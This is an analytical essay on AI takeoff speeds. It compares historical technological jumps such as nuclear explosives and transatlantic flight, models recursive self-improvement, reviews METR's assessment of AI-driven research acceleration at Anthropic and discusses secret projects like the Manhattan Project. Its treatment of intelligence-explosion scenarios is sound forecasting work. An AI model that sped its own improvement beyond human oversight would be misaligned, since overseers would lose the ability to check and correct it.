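Nuclear weapons, which people often compare with AI, caused one of the largest of the ten jumps. The standard measure of an explosive is how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best value rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500, a rise of about 11 more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years.

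Physics left little room for a gradual rise in explosive power from chemical to nuclear weapons. Nuclear reactions typically release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones (Grace, 2015, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*), and nothing falls in the roughly thousandfold gap between the strongest chemical source and the weakest nuclear one.

The price of explosive energy did not jump in the same way. AI Impacts estimated the cost, in 2014 dollars, of explosive energy equivalent to one ton of TNT.

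| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs, 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs, 1946, average with development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | about $400 |

An additional bomb in 1946 cost about $335 million and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. The average cost per bomb was higher because it divides the wartime project's full $20 billion cost among the nine bombs that existed by then. These figures are rough. The figures for conventional explosives exclude the cost of the rest of the bomb, and there is no long series of prices for comparison. But the figures don't suggest that nuclear weapons were cheap for their explosive power when they first appeared.

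There were therefore thousands of years of progress at once in what one plane could carry, but there may have been none in price. A new AI method could also jump on one measure and not on another. If it learned a profession from a thousandth of the usual data but cost as much to run as the professional's salary, researchers would see an enormous jump and employers would hardly notice. Forecasters who predict a jump should say in advance which measure they expect to jump.

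Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that when Yudkowsky and others compare AI to nuclear technology, they usually mean the chain reaction in a pile of nuclear fuel, not the power of the explosion. The reaction dies out if every 100 atoms that split cause 99 more to split, but it grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand rounds if they cause 101. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. We can't judge whether he is right from the history of explosives, because that depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one.

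### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

John Alcock and Arthur Brown's transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can cause a jump. They crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the flight equalled 351 years of progress in how fast a military load could cross the ocean.

The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour in 1903. Liners averaged that speed by about 1909, so even if the plane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Planes got faster gradually over the next 16 years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then jumped to reflect all of that progress at once. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of planes could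 have predicted the jump.

AI might cross a similar threshold. Suppose an accountant's job has ten parts, and a company will replace the accountant only when AI can do all ten reliably. AI could improve steadily at every part for years without replacing anyone, and then job losses could jump within months of it mastering the last part.

The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warship growth was accelerating, and if all ships followed the same curve, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead. METR's time horizon has also been doubling faster than it used to, so a new model might be far ahead of the old trend but close to the new one.

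### AI Impacts' conclusion and its weak points

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to put the chance of a large jump in AI "above the extremely low base rate for all technologies". It called this an open question on which many thinkers disagree.

Some people expect a jump because intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. Others expect a jump because a company could copy the first AGI onto thousands of machines. A new audio player can also be copied onto thousands of machines, but it causes no jump because every computer already has a slightly worse one. A third argument is that AI might have to be far better than people at some skills before it can replace them at a whole job. AI Impacts answers that new technology can usually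 work alongside people first.

The audio player argument depends on the assumption that slightly worse AI will already be widespread, which Byrnes denies. So it supports a gradual arrival through scaling, but does little to counter his prediction about a new method.

AI Impacts also wrote its conclusion before finishing the count, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the count was complete, Grace said jumps seemed more common than she had thought, though still not very common. "Extremely low" is therefore too strong for the final results. The replies to individual arguments don't depend on the count, and most still hold.

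### Did AI Impacts count too many jumps or too few?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* says that it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, not ordinary ones. Its rate of jumps should therefore be too high for technology in general. However, it could study only things with good historical data, and its test for robust jumps may have excluded some real ones. For example, the price of books fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, but it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, probably because paper replaced parchment.

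A forecaster commenting on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021) tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list of 50 technologies from Wikipedia. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had or might have had a big jump, compared with the 5% that had come up repeatedly in the conversation. The 12 included printing, aviation, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, which biologists use to copy DNA.

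His list was less biased towards jumps, but his judgments were less exact. He mostly relied on encyclopedia articles and did not measure how many years each jump was worth. Other readers disputed some of his cases. He listed the type of transistor used in modern chips as a possible big jump, but one reader replied that when this transistor appeared in 1959, the number of calculations a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate.

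The 24% is also the chance of a big jump at any point in a technology's history, which can span centuries. The chance of one just as AI reaches human level must be lower, unless a jump is especially likely then. If AI could have at most one big jump, equally likely at any of ten points, a 24% chance overall would mean a 2.4% chance at human level. Nobody knows how many such points there are, so we can't tell from the sample whether 5% is too low.

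Yudkowsky rejects the idea that nuclear weapons were gradual in any important sense. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, with no slightly worse version to provide a warning. An Astral Codex Ten reader complained more generally that people can always find some measure, after the event, on which progress looks smooth. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the price of explosives to argue that 1945 was an ordinary year. It is a weaker criticism of AI Impacts, which reported both results and had a reason to look at price, because theories of gradual progress predict smooth improvement in value for money more strongly than in power per kilogram.

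In the 2021 conversation, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued over whether such comparisons are useful at all. Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 learning from aliens that new physics would make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. He thought the history of ships and buildings would be almost no help in estimating how much more damage such a bomb could do, and that even a little uncertain physics would be better. Shah would have started with how often other technologies had caused a comparable jump. If one in 20 had, he would have begun with a probability of 5% and raised it on hearing that the bomb depended on entirely new physics. He saw no equivalent reason to raise the probability for AI, because he thought the human brain was probably not fundamentally different from existing neural networks.

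So the two men disagree more about what AGI will be than about history. If it comes from scaling, Shah's low starting estimate seems reasonable. If it needs a principle as new to computer science as nuclear energy was to the makers of explosives, the record of other technologies is a much poorer guide. A forecaster can use both views by estimating the chance of a jump separately for scaling and for a new principle.

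The first version of a technology can be weak even when it uses a new principle. Another reader of the conversation compared nuclear weapons with steam engines. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient an engine could be. Without that theory, engineers had to improve the early engines by trial and error, and the engines wasted most of their fuel. Physicists understood nuclear reactions before they built a bomb, so they could calculate what it would do. Wartime secrecy and the enormous cost of uranium and plutonium also gave them good reasons not to build a weak one first.

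AI researchers have worked more like the engineers who developed the steam engine, finding what works long before anyone can explain it. If they discover the next method in the same way, its first version will probably be poor. A method derived from a complete theory of the brain might work well from the start, as the atomic bomb did.

### How AI's own breakthroughs arrived

Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' study jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress at its earlier rate. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace was struck by a point only four years ahead of the trend. The other case was AlexNet, the program that made deep learning famous.

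Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the standard training method widely known, but its major success came only in 2012, when researchers had fast graphics chips and over a million labelled photographs. In a yearly image-recognition competition, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, cut it to 15.3%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that drop would have taken a little over four years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend, though a trend based on only two earlier results is very uncertain.

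The transformer had a quicker but less dramatic start. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in June 2017. It beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on a standard English-to-German translation test, which was roughly a year's progress at the time. Most people noticed the transformer only when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Much of its advantage appeared only as models grew, as the ablation experiments suggested.

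ChatGPT depended on a second idea from 2017. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI later used similar comparisons to train language models to follow instructions. In early 2022, people preferred the answers of one such model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The smaller model's scores on ordinary language tests hardly improved, and some got worse. Yet ChatGPT, which used this training, gained an estimated 100 million users in two months. To the public, this was one of the most sudden advances in the history of AI, though most benchmarks showed nothing unusual.

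The technique of having large models write out intermediate steps dates from January 2022. Less than three years later, in September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained specifically to reason this way. According to OpenAI, the preview solved about 45% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. The full version of o1, released in December, solved 74%. Even if earlier models had been gaining 12 points a year, the rise from 12% to 74% would have taken them about five years.

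On METR's broader test, progress sped up. The doubling time of the 50% time horizon was about six months between GPT-4 and o1, close to the long-term rate, and less than four months between o1 and GPT-5. Companies also changed other things in that period, so reasoning may not explain all of the speedup.

| Idea | From idea to wide notice | Effect on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1986 to 2012 | About three years' progress at once in image recognition |
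| Transformer | 2017 to 2022 | About one year's progress in translation |
| Chat training | 2017 to 2022 | Little or none on ordinary language tests |
| Reasoning models | 2022 to 2024 | Large jump in mathematics, then faster progress in time horizons |

Grace found something similar in other technologies. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The lasting effect of a new AI method may likewise be faster progress rather than the initial jump.

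Some evidence does favour jumps. Astral Codex Ten accepts Yudkowsky's view that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were real jumps. Both were specialised systems in fields that had attracted far less money than language models do now. A reader of Astral Codex Ten remarked that AlphaGo's developers could watch it improve step by step, while the public saw only the result.

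None of the four ideas in the table brought anything like a century of progress, or even ten years on a broad measure. The delays also became shorter. But four successful ideas are a small sample, and the table leaves out every idea that has yet to work.

### How long until the next paradigm?

Many sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly but think AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the second step in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He estimated the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If a method is *a* years old, then

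chance that its successor takes more than *t* further years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to be at any point in the method's life. There is then a 25% chance that at least three quarters of that life has passed. Transformers were about nine years old, so in that case they would have at most three years left. There is a 50% chance that at least half has passed, which would leave at most nine years. Alexander also applied the rule to deep learning, which he dated to 2010.

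| Chance that a successor has arrived | After transformers | After deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

A sceptic who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough as important as the transformer should therefore give about a 25% chance that the breakthrough will arrive by 2029, which is about when many supporters of scaling expect AGI. Alexander is right on his main point, that needing a new paradigm is not enough to rule out AGI in the next few years. But anyone who accepts the 2029 estimate must also accept the same formula's 25% chance that no successor to the transformer will arrive before 2053.

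The rule works best when age is almost the only thing we know. It would give a nine-year-old a median of nine more years to live, which is far too low given how long people usually live. It also fails if we have a special reason to ask at a particular moment. A wedding guest should not give an hour-old marriage even odds of ending within the next hour. People may be asking about the successor to transformers now because they see signs of trouble, in which case the wait could be shorter than the rule suggests. They may also be asking because the success of transformers has made many people interested in AI, which would tell us little about when transformers will be replaced.

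The answer also depends on what counts as a paradigm. If reasoning models started a new one in September 2024, the current paradigm was less than two years old when Alexander wrote, and the median wait for the next one is also less than two years. Alexander avoids this problem by counting only advances as big as the transformer, but the size of an advance is clear only in hindsight.

His own list of breakthroughs offers a rough test of the rule. It has no entries between multi-layer neural networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the first of these, the rule would have predicted a median wait of nine more years, but the actual wait was 34. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this case doesn't refute it, but it does show how far off the median can be.

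Alexander thinks the next wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests, because there are many more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. Suppose the amount of research grows by 20% a year and breakthroughs depend on research rather than time. Researchers would then do as much work in the next three and a quarter years as in the past nine, so the median wait would fall from nine years to three and a quarter. But new ideas may also become harder to find. Alexander believes the two effects have usually cancelled out, and if they still do, nine years remains the better estimate.

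AGI might still be far off even if a new paradigm arrives soon, because the first one might fix the wrong problem. If AGI needs two independent advances and each has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance that both will is only about 6%. A new method would also need time to mature, as transformers did in the five years before ChatGPT. Alexander expects this to go faster next time because companies spent most of those five years building larger models and now have the computers they need.

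He concludes that extending the present trend is the best way to forecast AI even if language models cannot reach AGI. He expects that if they stalled, companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already knew about, and progress would continue from the same point. This is plausible if a good alternative is already available. The gap between 1967 and 2010 suggests there may not be one, although neural network researchers in those decades lacked the computers and data that companies have today.

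## Measurements inside AI companies: how much AI speeds up AI research

Progress could also become sudden without a new paradigm if AI systems did the research that improves AI. A better system would do that research faster, so the next improvement would come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement, in 1965 and predicted that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". AI companies already use their models for most of their coding and some of their experiments, so researchers can begin to measure how strong the loop is.

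### The condition for runaway progress

Economists use a simple model of how research produces new ideas. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when effort increases. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the software gets better.

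If people do all the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain its rate of progress. If AI does all of it instead, and research effort R is proportional to A, then software twice as good does twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Small differences between the exponents λ and β have large effects. Suppose A first doubles in six months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take five years if λ and β were equal, and about ten years if λ were smaller by 0.2. If λ were larger by 0.2, each doubling would take 13% less time than the one before, so ten would take less than three years, and in the model A would become infinite in less than four. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth, but A could become very large first.

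Researchers can estimate the exponents from the history of computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort on chips had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. About four doublings of effort had therefore offset the growing difficulty of about 21 doublings of transistors, which makes λ about five times β. Progress would have kept accelerating if better chips had added research effort in proportion, but they did not because people were still doing most of the research.

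Estimates for software give less support to the idea of an explosion. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied several kinds of software and found λ slightly below β for the chess program Stockfish and above β for most of the others, with wide margins of error. Outsiders cannot make a good estimate for today's language models because companies do not publish how much research effort they put in.

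### The limit set by experiments

AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think, and better software does not produce more chips. Suppose that research effort depends equally on thinking, whether by people or AI, and on compute for experiments:

R = thinking^0.5 × compute^0.5

With a fixed number of chips, doubling the thinking multiplies R by only 1.41, so progress speeds up only if λ/2 is larger than β. If λ were 0.8 and β were 0.6, progress would keep speeding up without the chip limit but slow down with it.

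The limit is stricter if thinking cannot replace experiments at all. A project that spends 40% of its time waiting for results can go at most 2.5 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

AI could loosen the limit by choosing experiments better and finding mistakes before a run starts. More efficient software would also let the same chips train more test models. That helps less if the tests have to be nearly as large as the final model, and the ablation experiments suggest that the most valuable changes show their full benefit only at large scale. Companies are still buying chips quickly, so AI can speed up progress today even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself once the supply of chips stops growing.

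### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

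The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

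Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the Epoch index correspond to about one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year, its models' time horizon would have quadrupled each year. At 20 points a year, it would grow 16-fold each year.

The estimate depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the rise to 1.9 to these newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had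 otherwise stayed the same.

The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

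A company that starts behind can also improve quickly by catching up, and Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public data. The best score from any company has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year on Epoch's index since the end of 2024, which gives his view some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models. That acceleration came from a new training method and could have happened without AI doing the research.

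### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research advance might have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

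If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply, this guess implies that AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, to a twofold acceleration, and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The other rows apply the same calculation to the ends of METR's range.

| Total acceleration | Speed-up from AI | Speed-up from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.05× |
| 2× | 1.7× | 1.15× |
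| 3× | 2.4× | 1.25× |

If the contributions add instead, AI's part of the twofold acceleration is 1.8. Both figures compare October 2026 with a period when researchers already had some help from AI, so the speed-up over research without AI would be somewhat larger.

By Google DeepMind's estimates, hardware multiplies effective compute by about 3.75 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 3, for a total of 11.25. Doubling the pace would fit two years of that progress into one, a 127-fold gain. If hardware still supplied only 3.75 of it, everything else would have to supply a factor of 34 instead of 3. A 1.3-fold speedup, the low end of METR's range, would still require a factor of about 6. These industry-wide numbers may not fit Anthropic, and the calculation assumes that index scores rise steadily with each multiplication of effective compute. But the calculation explains why METR had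 thought a marked acceleration unlikely without a remarkable increase in inputs other than compute.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. A company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without making its training runs grow faster, so their finding is compatible with METR's conclusion about training compute, though it is harder to reconcile with the 80%.

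Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The simple model, in which better software adds a proportional amount of research effort, therefore does not yet describe Anthropic. People still choose much of the work and have to check it.

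### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable worry for a company that thinks rapid progress is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also keep the details secret.

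Readers can examine the benchmark trend but not reconstruct the 80% figure. They also have to trust METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months. METR itself is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

METR had some reasons to be gentle with Anthropic. It depends on companies for access, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic denied a few requests for data and dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

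Nevertheless, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on the most important number, how much AI speeds up the company's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version contained a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

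The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had made 2 a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to cross it, the company has to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it might cross it "imminently".

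OpenAI set a much higher bar in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top level for self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. Even METR's upper figure of 3 would fall short of a fivefold speed-up. The two companies can therefore mean quite different things by "self-improvement" in their announcements.

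### From more code to more progress

Anthropic's own figures for how much AI helps its staff are far larger than METR's figure for progress.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8× |
| Staff's median estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4× |
| Staff's estimate with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12× |
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | about 2× |

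The Decoder reports that the company calls the figure for code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and thinks the true benefit is somewhat below the fourfold gain its 130 respondents gave. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. In a simple version of such a calculation, research output is code^s multiplied by (other work)^(1−s), where s is the importance of code. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 2.3 if s is 0.4, but by only 1.7 if s is 0.25. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

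Staff could also become much more productive without the company's progress speeding up as much. For progress to speed up 1.7-fold, λ would have to be about 0.22 if effort rose 12-fold, or about 0.4 if it rose fourfold. Either extra effort helps very little, perhaps because experiments take so long, or staff overestimate how much AI helps them. METR treated the 12-fold figure, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

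In 2025 METR ran a controlled trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. The tools are much better now, and METR (2026) thought it likely that programmers had started to benefit by early 2026. It could not reliably measure the benefit in a new trial, because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The trial therefore missed those who would have lost most by working without it, which probably made the estimated benefit too small. METR also found it hard to record how long a task takes when one person runs several agents at once.

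People report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work than when asked about speed. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold speed-up but said AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. A researcher can finish three analyses in the time one used to take but learn little from the extra two. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

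Anthropic's experiments avoid some of the problems with surveys. In one, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, AI agents and people worked on the same research problem. The agents closed 97% of a measured performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents' result is impressive, but the problem had a clear score. In a second experiment, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This improvement was smaller, on a task closer to the judgment that models lack.

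In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an error in how they judge leadership would affect the whole series. According to thezvi, when the company released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, it estimated that progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold.

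### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's strongest objection to forecasts of imminent self-improvement is that AI agents remain unreliable at researchers' ordinary work. His 80% horizons (the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time) are 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid self-improvement, implied horizons more than 100 times longer.

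By contrast, OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can do some tasks of that length and still fail far too often to meet Naam's 80% standard.

It may also be useful long before it meets that standard. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task, needs half an hour to explain it to an agent and check the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. In March, OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 23% on tasks of about that length. At that rate, she spends 2.8 hours on average and gains almost nothing. At 46%, their rate in October, she spends 2.1 hours and works about 1.4 times as fast. Below 17%, she would lose time by using the agent. Research could therefore speed up fairly sharply even if agents improve steadily,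 once they save more time than it takes to explain tasks to them and check their work.

This helps to reconcile Naam's data with METR's. A short horizon at 80% reliability reflects how capable the agents are, while METR measured a change in how fast they improve, which can rise even when their ability is low. A constant gap between benchmark tasks and real ones would delay progress in real work without slowing it.

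Naam also claims that the rate is lower, citing the gap that widened at OpenAI between June and October. Four months is a short period, and researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. If so, a constant success rate would hide real progress. METR's assessment could instead overstate progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the assessment may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so scores on them could rise twice as fast while the ability to run a messy project improved at the old pace.

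The two sets of data also come from different companies. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's figures because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, and METR has not done a comparable study of progress at OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic released success rates for its staff's tasks, that could settle much of this disagreement.

### Will the acceleration continue?

A doubled pace does not show that λ is larger than β. Researchers went from using AI for very little to using it every day, which would raise research effort once even if models then stopped improving. Progress would step up to a faster pace, which could later fade. METR's main estimate has this form, since it compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it. In runaway progress, the pace would keep rising. METR lists signs that some growth rates have risen further recently among the reasons its estimate may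 be too low.

Suppose that every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth would take one year at the present speed, the following two would take six months, and the two after that three months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the periods together would add up to two years. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's assessment. But these calculations assume compounding, which the data cannot yet establish.

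Most of the speed-up would come late, according to another calculation. If AI did 26% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. A modest acceleration today could therefore be followed by a very large one once people have little left to do, provided that experiments don't become the bottleneck first. Thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's index and got near-complete automation by the end of 2027. The last few per cent may be much harder to automate than the first 26, because companies start by handing over the work that is easiest to specify.

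Growth in spending seems likely to slow between 2028 and 2030, which would give forecasters a better test of whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. If AI still improved faster every year while the supply of chips for experiments grew more slowly, this feedback loop would be strong enough to sustain itself. If progress slowed along with growth in the chip supply, AI would have been valuable to researchers, but their work would still have depended on hardware.

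## Secret development: past cases and what could be hidden today

Without access to Anthropic's unreleased models, METR would have put the company's pace of progress lower. Keeping such models private is a mild form of secrecy, and people who talk about secret AI often mean something larger. Some claim that AGI already exists and its owners are hiding it. Others claim only that a hidden project could reach AGI before the known companies do. A more modest claim is that the known companies have internal models some months ahead of anything the public can use. Events in 2026 confirmed this last claim, but they are weak evidence for the other two, because a company's internal models can be months ahead of its products and still be years from AGI.

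### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the standard example of a huge secret project. It began in 1942, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion at the time. The army built towns for it, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. Most Americans first heard of both the project and the jump in explosive power in August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

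Very few of the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers knew what they were making. At Oak Ridge, young women watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range, without knowing that the machines separated uranium. Most members of Congress voted for the project's funding without knowing its purpose. Truman, as a senator in 1943, asked about the spending and agreed to stop asking when the secretary of war told him the project was secret. He got his first full briefing nearly two weeks after he became president.

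A project's secrecy depends more on how many people understand it than on how many work on it. Suppose each person who knows the purpose has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. Fifty such people would have a 61% chance of keeping the secret for a year, while 500 would have less than a 1% chance. A worker who watches a dial without knowing what the project is for adds little risk, because she has little to leak.

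All this hid the project from American voters, but not from Soviet physicists. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Soviet air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery about uranium he had helped make in 1940. He found no response, and the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, four months before the US Army formally set up the Manhattan Project.

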